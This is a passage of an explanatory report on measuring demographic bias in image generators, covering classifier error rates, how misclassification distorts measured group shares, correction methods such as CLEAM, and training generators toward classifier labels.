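Scheuerman and colleagues used people's own gender hashtags as reference labels. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own posts, and kept only clear pictures of a single face. On average, services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft correctly classified 98.3% of the pictures tagged #woman, 97.6% of those tagged #man, 87.3% of those of trans women and 70.5% of those of trans men. Amazon's service correctly classified only 61.7% of the pictures of trans men. For people who used #nonbinary, #agender or #genderqueer, Scheuerman and colleagues assigned an accuracy of 0% rather than calculating it, because none of the services could return a correct answer.

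These percentages measure how often the services match a person's stated gender. Strangers might also have taken some of the trans men for women, but the test did not include strangers' judgments, so it cannot show how often the services would disagree with human viewers. The 70.5% is therefore a poor basis for estimating error on generated images of people, who have only a perceived gender.

Scheuerman and colleagues infer that the services they tested accept a narrower range of appearances as male than as female. In *Gender Shades*, however, the more common error was labeling women as male. The gender a classifier over-counts evidently depends on whose pictures it is given, so a correction based on one population may make counts less accurate for another.

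### Races that classifiers confuse

Race is harder to classify than gender, and most of the difficulty is in a few categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo had earlier found low agreement on Latino faces. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies Latino and Southeast Asian as especially ambiguous categories in FairFace because both overlap visually with neighboring groups. It advises treating accuracy on FairFace as agreement with the annotators' perceptions.

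That paper tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on about 2,000 FairFace photographs divided equally among the seven races and two genders. Models that write their answers one word at a time were consistently better at classifying race than diffusion models, which fill in the whole answer over several passes. Two of the diffusion models had the same image-processing component and training procedure but different language models, and they confused different races, so some of the confusion must come from the language model and not from the faces. The diffusion models always named one of the permitted categories, so an auditor would get no warning that a face was hard to classify.

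Larger projects now use such models to produce the reference labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) set out to label the people in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web pictures used to train other models. The researchers trained one classifier for gender, which reached 97.2% accuracy, and another for race. To build the training data for race, they had three multimodal models label seven million pictures, a million for each category. They kept only the pictures on which the models agreed with one another and with the keyword used to retrieve the picture. The race classifier reached 87.4% accuracy, which the researchers call strong, given how little people agree about race. But filtering by consensus favors clear cases, and the classifier still disagreed with the consensus about one time in eight.

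### Generated pictures

Most of these classifiers were trained on photographs, and researchers often test them on photographs before applying them to generated pictures. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, trained a race and gender classifier on FairFace, evaluated it on FairFace's validation photographs and then used it to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. For their audit of occupations, they prompted the generator for close-up, forward-facing headshots and excluded cartoons and paintings. This keeps the generated pictures similar to the classifier's training photographs but limits the audit to one kind of picture.

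*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked the tools against people's judgments of 6,000 generated pictures. Three generators each made 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two annotators labeled every picture separately and then discussed their differences. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.86. The annotators did not assign a gender to 12.5% of the pictures, mostly because the picture showed no visible face, no person or several people.

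Seven existing tools then labeled the same pictures. FairFace, Face++ and MiVOLO are dedicated face or person classifiers. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, and the captions here were "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are variants meant to discard unclear pictures. BLIP-2 answers a written question about the picture. Lyu and colleagues added their own tool, CLIP-Enhance, which uses a face detector to reject unclear pictures and CLIP to label the rest.

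| Tool | Men labeled correctly | Women labeled correctly | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 66.2% | 45.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 98.9% | 15.0% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% |
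| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% |

Every tool was less accurate on women than on men. Overall accuracy hides this because the generators produced more than two and a half times as many men as women. Face++ was 91.6% accurate overall but misclassified nearly a quarter of the women, even though by 2018 it had nearly closed its gender gap on parliamentary portraits.

CLIP-Prob has the highest overall accuracy, 98.2%, but is one of the worst tools for an audit. It discards four out of five clear pictures because it keeps only those on which CLIP is at least 90% confident. For the generator Dreamlike, it overstated the bias score, which averages the imbalance between men and women over all prompts, by 27%. FairFace's error on the same score never exceeded 6%.

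CLIP and CLIP-Uncertain use the same underlying model, but CLIP labeled 90% of women correctly and CLIP-Uncertain only 37%. CLIP-Uncertain first classifies the picture as showing a person or an object, then matches it to one of three captions, including one for "a person with an uncertain gender". Researchers who report only that they used "CLIP" therefore leave out the procedure and captions, which can affect the labels more than the choice of model does.

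These accuracy figures apply only to people whom both annotators eventually labeled male or female. Pictures on which the two could not agree were classed as unclear. The test therefore does not measure accuracy for androgynous people, and it does not cover race.

### Missing faces and extra people

Lyu and colleagues found that 18.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were unclear, compared with 7.2% of Stable Diffusion 3's. Plain CLIP cannot abstain, so it assigns a gender even to an empty room or the back of a head, and it makes more of these arbitrary assignments for Stable Diffusion XL.

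The results for FairFace and Face++ suggest that requiring a visible face removes most of the problem, but pictures with several prominent people remain. CLIP-Enhance therefore also rejects a picture if the second-largest figure takes up more than half the area of the largest, and crops the remaining pictures to the main person. This rule suits prompts that ask for one person, but for "a group of nurses" it would discard the pictures the auditor wants, so the tool has to find and label each face separately instead.

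Face detectors also fail. Face++ could not return predictions for Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. In Qiu and colleagues' mugshots, Microsoft's service returned no prediction for 72 faces, 67 of them men. Qiu and colleagues counted these as errors, and they make up 32 of the service's 73 errors on white men. The August 2018 re-audit of *Gender Shades* instead excluded undetected faces from its calculations. If a detector misses one group more often than others, excluding its failures makes the classifier look fairer than the whole system is.

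### The October 2026 validation

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön published the most favorable results for generated faces in October 2026. They compared classifier labels with the group named in the prompt. They prompted two recent generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for groups of two, three or four people of the same race and gender. They kept a picture only if a face detector found exactly the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

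FairFace labeled 95.7% of the faces correctly by race and 99.7% by gender. CLIP scored 95.3% and 99.9%, and DeepFace, an open-source face analysis package, scored 87.7% and 92.7%. Race was easier for CLIP because it chose among only the four races in the test. FairFace could answer with a category that the researchers had dropped, such as Latino, and did so for 2.5% of faces. DeepFace gave an unusable answer for 7.5%.

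The researchers also measured how far the three tools agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half of all labels are "female", labels paired at random would differ half the time. If the tools differ on 3% of faces, alpha is then 1 − 0.03/0.50, or 0.94. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report an alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender.

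The agreement figure for gender is slightly too high to be consistent with the error rates published with it. FairFace and CLIP got almost every face right and DeepFace got 7.3% wrong, so pairs of tools must have differed on about 5% of faces on average. That gives an alpha of about 0.90 at most, which would still be high, unless the calculation excluded some faces.

Using the prompt as the reference label costs little, yields an equal number of requests for each group, and does not depend on the judgment of two annotators. It can understate the classifier's accuracy, because the generator sometimes draws a person who does not match the prompt and the mismatch is counted as a classifier error.

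The greater risk is that stereotyped pictures make the test too easy. Generators may make race and gender more obvious when the prompt names them, as in "a Black woman", than when it doesn't, as in "a lawyer". AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes, and other generators may stereotype named groups similarly. CLIP has a further advantage because both generators in the validation use a CLIP text encoder to interpret the prompt, so the tool that labels the faces is related to a component that helped produce them.

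Lyu and colleagues report similar results. When the prompt left gender open and people supplied the reference labels, FairFace classified 88.3% of women correctly, compared with 99.7% of faces for another type of prompt. The images also came from different generators, so the type of prompt may not explain the whole drop.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also report results from conditions closer to those in which they use the classifier. Their method assigns a race and gender to each figure during image generation, without mentioning either in the prompt. In one trial, FairFace's label matched the assigned race 71% of the time and the assigned gender 81% of the time. They attribute part of the shortfall to weak steering and part to "classifier noise". The validation results cannot be used to separate the two, because a partly steered face may fall between categories and the validation set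 contains few such faces, if any.

Classifiers can make the same mistakes, so high agreement among them does not show that they are accurate. In Qiu and colleagues' test on MORPH, the three gender classifiers all mislabeled the same 540 photographs of African-American women. Given each classifier's error rate, independent errors would have coincided on about 11 photographs. Some of the overlap probably comes from repeated photographs of the same person or from mistakes in the records. Qiu and colleagues emphasize the many errors that the classifiers did not share, but they also suggest that unusual hair length and poor exposure could have misled all three.

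### Background and occupation as cues

Some of the gender cues that Meister and colleagues found in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) are in the background, unlike hair, which is part of the person. To see how much depended on particular objects, they trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the objects in each picture, then repeatedly removed objects from its input to try to "break" it. They concluded that "gender artifacts are everywhere", so deleting a few suspicious objects is unlikely to solve the problem.

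For an audit of occupations, classifier errors that depend on an image's setting are worse than random errors. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate hospital wards with women. If a developer improves an image generator so that half its nurses look like men, the classifier may still label some of those men as female because of the ward, and the audit will understate the improvement.

Cropping to the face removes much of this information. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* compared tight crops of FairFace photographs with loose ones that kept some background. For the models that write one word at a time, accuracy on gender changed by less than four percentage points. However, both sets of crops were photographs that showed the person's face clearly.

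*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four vision-language models on pictures without visible signs of gender. The researchers generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, including firefighter, nurse and chef, and a person checked each one and discarded any that showed signs of gender. The researchers then asked the models to describe what the figure was doing, or to guess whether it was male or female, and compared the answers with the models' internal representations. The paper reports that the models suppress female representations when the figure's gender is ambiguous. The models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models now available.

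In their comparison, Lyu and colleagues ask BLIP-2 "does the person look like a male or a female?", which nearly forces it to guess. Their annotators could label a picture of a faceless firefighter as unclear. A model that has to choose can only go by the uniform and the setting, so an audit would record the model's assumptions about firefighters as a fact about the generator.

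## How classifier errors distort group shares

Auditors usually publish one summary number per prompt or per generator instead of a classifier's individual labels. They can use simple algebra to predict how the classifier's errors affect that number.

### Common summary metrics

The simplest metric is the group share itself, such as the 0.30 share of women among the generated doctors. It shows both the direction and the size of an imbalance, while most other metrics measure only the distance from equal shares.

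One of these is Shen and colleagues' average gap over all pairs of groups. With two groups, this is just the difference between the share of women and the share of men. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, examine an older metric, the fairness discrepancy, which is the straight-line distance between the measured shares and equal shares of 1/K for each of K groups:

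discrepancy = √(sum of (share − 1/K)² over all groups)

Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, is the sum of −share × log₂(share) over all groups. It is highest when the shares are equal and 0 when every picture shows the same group.

| Share of women | Pairwise gap | Discrepancy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
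| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Entropy barely changes near an even split. If a generator draws 40% women and 60% men, entropy is only 3% below its maximum, so the 20-point gap looks negligible.

The scales also depend on the number of groups. The pairwise gap is largest when every face falls into one group. With K groups, that maximum is 2/K, or 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight. Before training, Shen and colleagues' generator scored 0.67 for gender, 0.42 for race and 0.21 for the eight combinations of the two. Gender had the highest raw score but the lowest relative to its maximum, at 67%, compared with 84% for both race and the combinations. Teo and Cheung proposed dividing every score by its maximum because the scales differ.

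Auditors can also miss bias if they pool pictures across occupations before computing group shares. If a generator draws only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled share of women can be 0.5. Shen and colleagues score each occupation separately and then average the scores, which would give this generator the worst possible score of 1.

### Shrinkage and offset

Let p be the true share of women, a0 the fraction of women that the classifier labels correctly and a1 the fraction of men that it labels correctly. The pictures labeled "female" consist of correctly labeled women and mislabeled men:

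measured share = p × a0 + (1 − p) × (1 − a1)

The gap, women minus men, is twice the share of women minus 1. Substituting gives:

measured gap = true gap × (a0 + a1 − 1) + (a0 − a1)

The factor (a0 + a1 − 1) shrinks the gap. If a generator draws mostly men, there are more men than women to mislabel, so equal error rates move more pictures into the smaller group than out of it. A classifier that assigned labels by coin toss would have a factor of 0 and would make every generator look balanced. The second term, (a0 − a1), is an offset that moves the measured gap toward the group the classifier recognizes more reliably, by the same amount whatever the true gap.

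Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of women and 98% of men. The factor is then 0.88 and the offset is −0.08.

| True share of women | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 54.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 81.2% |

When a generator draws equal numbers of women and men, the classifier reports 46% women, so a developer aiming for equal shares would adjust a generator that had already met the target. Tuning it until the classifier reports 50% would raise the true share of women to about 54.5%. The classifier's errors cancel out when one picture in six shows a woman, because it then labels as many women male as men female. It overcounts women below that share and undercounts them above it. The same classifier can therefore overstate the share of women among plumbers and understate it among nurses.

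Published error rates can produce larger distortions. With the error rates that Lyu and colleagues found for FairFace on generated pictures, a set that the classifier labels as 50% women would actually be about 56% women. With the rates they found for Face++, it would be about 64% women.

Comparisons between generators are less distorted, provided the error rates stay the same, because the offset cancels and only the shrinkage remains. A true rise from 30% to 50% women is measured as a rise from 28.4% to 46%, so the audit understates the rise by 12% but shows the correct direction. This is a good argument for using classifier-based audits to track changes in the share. It doesn't extend to metrics that ignore the direction of the gap. With the same classifier, the balanced generator gets a pairwise gap of 0.08, and the one with 54.5% women gets a gap of 0.

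With more than two groups, each group's measured share depends on which labels the misclassified faces receive. An auditor needs a table of confusion rates, which shows how often the classifier gives each label to members of each group. If 20% of the faces look Latino and the classifier recognizes a quarter of them, correct labels contribute only 5 percentage points to the measured Latino share. Faces from other groups that it mislabels as Latino may bring the share back up to 20%, so a correct share does not show that the individual labels are correct.

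Teo and Cheung tested classifiers on image sets with known group shares, which they built by sampling from existing pictures. Less accurate classifiers made balanced sets look more biased and completely one-sided sets look less biased. They called this shrinkage a "pinching effect". They also compared ways of turning shares into a score. With two groups, the choice made no difference to the average error. With sixteen groups, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.12 for scores based on absolute differences and 0.18 for the straight-line distance. The straight-line distance had a larger error because it squares the differences, which gives extra weight to the largest ones.

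### The sampling floor

Metrics that ignore the sign of the gap between group shares cannot reach 0 in practice, even with a perfect classifier. Shen and colleagues generated 60 images per occupation to measure gender bias. A balanced generator will rarely produce exactly 30 women and 30 men, and a chance surplus of women in one occupation does not cancel a surplus of men in another. For n images and K equally likely groups, the expected absolute gap between two groups' shares is approximately √(4/(πKn)), or about 0.10 for 60 images and two groups.

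| | Images per prompt | Before training | After joint training | Expected from a balanced generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Race, four classes | 80 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Gender and race | 160 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The third and fourth columns show the scores that Shen and colleagues report for their generator before and after they trained it on gender and race together. As measured by their own classifiers, the trained generator is closer to balance than its scores indicate. Averaging over the 50 test occupations makes the scores more stable but does not lower the floor, which is the score a balanced generator would get by chance. Subtracting the floor from every score would be wrong because chance adds very little to the average score when the true gap is large. Generating four times as many images halves the floor, and reporting signed differences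 in group share avoids it.

In small samples, the gap expected from chance can also hide classifier error. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of women and 98% of men, the expected gap between the measured shares of men and women from a balanced generator is about 0.12 with 60 images, barely more than the 0.10 expected from chance alone. With 6,000 images, the gap expected from chance falls to 0.01, but classifier error still produces a gap of 0.08.

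### Hand-labeled pictures from three generators

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, were the first to check such measurements in depth against hand-labeled output. They used two generative adversarial networks (GANs), StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which generate faces from random numbers rather than a prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled about 9,000 faces from each GAN by gender and by whether the hair was black, and about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion by gender. The researchers treated the group shares calculated from these labels as the true shares.

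They then measured the shares in the usual way, by drawing 30 batches of 400 pictures, classifying each picture and averaging. For StyleGAN2, where the workers had labeled 64.2% of the faces female, four classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Women correct | Men correct | Measured share of women | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 4.98% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 5.45% |
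| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 7.17% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 17.13% |

The relative error, which is the difference between the estimated and true shares as a percentage of the true share, ranged from 4.98% to 17.13% across both GANs and both attributes. VGG-16's labels made a generator that produced nearly two women for every man appear close to balanced. Even ResNet-18, which was about 97% accurate on average, gave a 95% interval of 60.2% to 61.8% from thousands of images, and this interval excludes the true share.

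For Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues used CLIP and found relative errors between 1.49% and 9.14%. The largest was less than two percentage points in absolute terms, but it was large relative to the true share of women, which was only 18.6% and which CLIP measured as 20.3%. Changing the wording of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the share of women from 18.6% for the face of "an individual" to 54.8% for "a person".

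Teo and colleagues also compared the errors they found with published improvements in fairness. Importance weighting, a well-known method, had a reported relative improvement of 2.35% for gender. Two later methods, one of them by Teo and colleagues, had improved on importance weighting by 0.75% and 0.32%. All three figures are smaller than 4.98%, the smallest error in the GAN tests, and the researchers say this casts doubt on the earlier results.

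This comparison is too harsh, because a classifier error that shifts the measured shares of two generators equally cancels in the difference between them. When Teo and colleagues remeasured importance weighting, the larger gender group's share fell from 72.7% to 68.0% without correction for classifier error and from 73.8% to 69.0% with it. The improvement was almost the same size in both cases, and the corrected intervals did not overlap. The 0.32% improvement is more doubtful, but mainly because of sampling error. It is equivalent to about 0.14 percentage points in the share, while ResNet-18's interval for StyleGAN2 extended 0.8 points either side of the estimate.

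### Correcting the measured share

Teo and colleagues' correction, Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), solves the first formula above for the true share:

corrected share = (measured share − (1 − a1)) ÷ (a0 + a1 − 1)

For ResNet-18, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) ÷ 0.930, or 0.638, close to the true 0.642. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. CLEAM also applies the formula to both ends of the confidence interval. For more than two groups, it solves equations built from the full table of confusion rates.

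CLEAM reduced the average relative error for gender across the four classifiers from 8.68% to 0.90% on StyleGAN2 and from 8.23% to 1.07% on StyleSwin. On Stable Diffusion, it reduced the average error from 5.75% to 0.44%, and its interval contained the true share for all four prompts. Applying the formula to the published figures for VGG-16 on StyleGAN2 gives 0.626, but Teo and colleagues report 0.636. With 0.626, the remaining error would be 2.4% instead of 0.93%, still far below the original 17%.

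The CLEAM correction helps most when the true shares are very unequal. In a test on real photographs with known shares, an age classifier that correctly classified about 75% of one group and 85% of the other measured a true share of 90% as 69%, and CLEAM recovered 90.5%. For a gender classifier with nearly equal accuracy on both groups, the uncorrected measurement of an even split was slightly better than the corrected one, because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

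Correcting a share makes it less precise. Dividing by 0.88 widens the interval by 14%, and dividing by VGG-16's 0.72 widens it by 39%. CLEAM also treats a0 and a1 as known constants, which is reasonable only if the validation set is large. If a developer estimated the 90% accuracy on women from 200 women, that uncertainty alone would add about 2.6 points either side of a corrected share near 54.5%. The formula can also return impossible values. If the example classifier labels 1% of pictured plumbers female, the corrected share is about −1%, which may be due to chance variation in the sample or to error rates that are wrong for these pictures.

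### When error rates change

CLEAM assumes that a classifier's error rates on one set of images hold on another. Teo and colleagues checked this with their hand labels and found that, for both GANs, the rates on generated faces were within about two percentage points of those on validation photographs. Using the rates from generated faces instead reduced the average error for gender on StyleGAN2 only from 0.90% to 0.68%.

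That test was easy because the GANs and the classifiers had all been trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the celebrity photographs. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured CLIP's error rates on the same photographs. These rates were also accurate for the generated images, but every prompt asked for a photo of a face.

CLIP correctly classified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in the celebrity photographs, so it slightly overcounted women. In Lyu and colleagues' later test on pictures of people at work, it was right about only 90.2% of women and, again, 97.5% of men. If 30% of such pictures show women, CLIP would measure 28.8%. Correcting that figure with the celebrity error rates would give 27.0%, which is farther from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The two teams may have used different versions of CLIP, but an auditor who borrows published error rates faces the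 same risk.

Training the generator can also change the classifier's error rates. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the U-Net, the part of the generator that removes noise step by step to form the picture, made the generator more likely to produce pictures that the classifier mislabeled. The classifier assigned one gender to some pictures that looked to people like the other. Error rates measured before such training no longer apply, so the developer needs people to label a sample of the new pictures.

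### Hard labels and continuous scores

The calculations so far treat each picture as wholly male or wholly female. Most classifiers first compute a continuous score for each category, and a developer can average these scores instead of assigning each picture a label. If 100 pictures of androgynous doctors each score 0.4 for "female", labelling each picture by its higher score gives a share of 0% women, while averaging the scores gives 40%.

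Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, compared hard labels, which assign each person the most likely category, with averaged scores. They used a commercial file of American voters whose vendor predicts each person's race. In North Carolina, they could check the predictions against the race that 6.4 million voters had reported themselves. Using the hard labels gave 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the self-reports. Averaging the scores would have left a shortfall of 16.3%, so the hard labels added the other 11.9 percentage points. Labeling only people with a top score of at least 0.8, another common practice, made the undercount worse and left 32% of voters without a label.

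Dong and colleagues proved that hard labels can misstate group shares even when the scores are calibrated, by as much as the classifier's average error. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 for a group belong to it. In the extreme case, the only information a classifier has is that 80% of the population is white. It correctly gives everyone a score of 0.8 for "white", and the hard labels then count everyone as white.

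Hard labels overstated the majority's share in the voter file, whereas the GAN measurements understated it. The same formula covers both results, because the direction of the error depends on which group gets the doubtful cases. When most people are white, a classifier that uses this base rate labels doubtful cases "white". It then classifies white voters correctly at a high rate and Black voters at a low rate, so the offset outweighs the shrinkage. Teo and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers from each group, so the training data gave those classifiers no such bias toward the majority.

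If a developer needs a label for each person, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing all the labels together so that their totals match the averaged scores. In North Carolina, this halved the total deviation from the self-reported shares and lowered individual accuracy only slightly, from 84.4% to 84.1%. Drawing each label at random according to the scores gave equally good totals, but individual accuracy was 77.6%.

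Hard labels can distort results more when an audit compares outcomes between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness*, a 2018 paper on measuring disparities without recorded group membership, gives a made-up example in which hard labels produce an estimated disparity of 100% when the true figure is 40%, because misclassification depends on the outcome. Suppose half of 100 women and half of 100 men in a set of generated pictures appear in subordinate poses. If the classifier mistakes 20 of the women in leading poses for men, 50 of the 80 people labeled as women are in subordinate poses, compared with 50 of the 120 labeled as men. The audit then reports a gap of 21 percentage points where none exists. The paper proposes weighting each person by the continuous scores instead, though this can also introduce bias.

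Based on these two papers, Dong and Wang recommend continuous scores for aggregate measurements, but they note that the advantage depends on calibration. Calibration can fail when a generator's group shares differ from those in the classifier's test photographs. Suppose the classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of women and men, so that half the faces scoring 0.5 are women. If a generator produces nine men for every woman, and the faces in each group resemble those in the photographs, only a tenth of its faces scoring 0.5 are women. Averaging the scores then overstates the share of women. CLEAM handles this case correctly because the classifier's error rates for each group have not changed.

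If the generator instead starts drawing more androgynous faces while the meaning of each score stays the same, the classifier makes more mistakes. CLEAM's error rates are then outdated, but the averaged scores remain correct. Teo and colleagues compared CLEAM with standard calibration methods and found an average error of 2.0% for CLEAM and at least 10.1% for the others. But they turned the calibrated scores back into hard labels before counting, so they did not test averaged scores. A developer who has hand-labeled some of the generator's own pictures can check which assumption fits those pictures better.

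## Training image generators toward classifier labels

Shen and colleagues use a classifier's labels both to train an image generator and to audit it. At each training step, their method compares the labels for a batch of generated images with a target distribution, then adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts such as "a photo of the face of a geologist, a person", using 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing.

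### How the training works

In the gender experiment, each round starts with 24 pictures for one prompt. A face detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates how likely that face is to be male or female.

The method then selects which faces should change. Suppose the target is half women and the classifier labels 20 of the 24 faces male. The method draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution, so each is equally likely to be "male" or "female". It then pairs the labels with the faces so that the total distance between the classifier's probabilities and the paired labels is as small as possible, which is an optimal transport problem. With two genders, if the draw contains 11 "female" labels, they go to the 11 faces with the highest probability of "female".

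Another draw might contain 9 or 14 such labels, so the method averages over the possible draws. Each face's target is the class it would receive most often, and the frequency of that class is the method's confidence in the target. In a batch of 24, the ten faces that score highest for "female" get the target "female" with a confidence of about 85% or more, and the ten that score lowest get "male". The four in between fall below the 80% threshold, so the method doesn't try to change their gender. Four of the ten faces with the target "female" already have that label. Training therefore pushes the other six toward "female", and these are the faces labeled male that had the highest "female" scores.

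The distributional alignment loss measures how far the faces are from their targets:

L_align = (1/N) × Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of pictures in the batch |
| Σ | Sum over all pictures, from i = 1 to N |
| xᵢ | Picture i, cropped to the face |
| h(xᵢ) | The classifier's probabilities for that face |
| yᵢ | The face's target class |
| cᵢ | Confidence in that target |
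| C | Confidence threshold, 0.8 in the gender experiment |
| 1[cᵢ ≥ C] | 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold, otherwise 0 |
| CE | Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target class |

If a face has the target label "female" and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.05, the cross-entropy is 3.0. Raising the probability to 0.95 reduces the cross-entropy to 0.05.

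With this loss alone, the generator could stop drawing geologists and produce whatever the classifier labels most confidently. Shen and colleagues therefore add two other losses:

L = L_align + λ_img × L_img + λ_face × L_face

For L_img, a frozen copy of the original generator makes a picture from the same prompt and starting noise. The loss penalizes differences between the old and new pictures, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, an image model trained without captions. L_face penalizes faces far from the nearest real face in a set of photographs. The two λs are weights. In the gender experiment, λ_img is 8 for a picture whose original already had the target gender. If the gender has to change, λ_img drops to 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face.

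To reduce the total loss, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would change the loss. The calculation runs backward through the classifier, the image and about 20 steps of noise removal. In a trial, the exact gradient became so large and erratic that 1,000 rounds of training achieved nothing. Shen and colleagues made the method work by leaving out the terms that link one step to another.

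### Results on old and new prompts

Shen and colleagues report the average gap between group shares for the 50 test occupations:

| Attributes in the target | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Training improved only the attributes it targeted. When Shen and colleagues trained for race alone, the gender gap grew slightly. The best rival method for gender, which edits the generator's predictions without using a classifier, reached 0.47. Evaluation with a classifier favors a method trained on a similar classifier, so people may not be able to see some of the lead over this rival.

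The effect weakened on prompts unlike those used in training. Shen and colleagues took 40 prompts from web image captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Training for both attributes reduced the race gap on these prompts only from 0.39 to 0.30 and left a gender gap of 0.32.

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for prompts on which the balance fails. A language model wrote prompts that did not mention gender, while small classifiers applied to the image generator's internal activations steered the language model toward wording that favored images of men or women. The researchers discarded prompts that revealed gender and labeled the resulting pictures with Shen and colleagues' own classifiers.

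| Prompts | Men, original generator | Men, after Shen and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' occupation prompts | 53% | 49% |
| Written by the language model alone | 69% | 59% |
| Found by searching for male bias | 91% | 76% |

The original generator looks balanced in the first row only because the figures pool all occupations. The 76% is a deliberately bad case and does not describe ordinary use. Even without a search, though, the trained generator produced 59% men from the language model's prompts. When Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that favored women, they raised the share of women only to 42%. Since the labels came from Shen and colleagues' classifiers, disagreement between classifiers can't explain these results. The trained generator had learned to balance gender mainly for prompts like those it was trained on.

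*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the share of generated images showing each demographic group can change with the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. It concludes that researchers need to test even generators trained for fairness at several settings.

### Pictures that mislead the classifier

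Shen and colleagues also compared training different parts of the generator for gender balance. One option is to train the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that guide the U-Net. Another is to train the U-Net itself. A third option leaves both unchanged and learns five artificial "words" to put in front of each prompt.

| Part trained | Gender gap | Similarity to the original picture (CLIP) |
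|---|---|---|
| Five artificial words | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Training the U-Net closes the gender gap just as far as training the text encoder and changes the pictures much less, so it looks better by these numbers. But Shen and colleagues warn that U-Net training made the generator "more capable at misleading the classifier" about gender and could spoil skin texture. The evidence is thin, because only the lead author checked the example pictures and the paper reports no error rate. Still, the high similarity score is consistent with the warning, since the pictures should have changed more if the U-Net had really replaced many of the men with women.

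The gradient gives the changes to the picture that would raise the classifier's probability of "female" fastest, but those changes may not make a viewer see a woman. Researchers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are pictures with small alterations that flip a classifier's label but hardly affect what people see. L_img adds to the problem because it penalizes any difference from the original picture. If the original shows a man and the target is "female", the loss is lowest for a picture that still resembles the man but gets the new label. Shen and colleagues reduce this effect by lowering the penalty on faces that have to change. L_face helps keep faces realistic, but it does not account for gender, so the nearest real face may be another man's.

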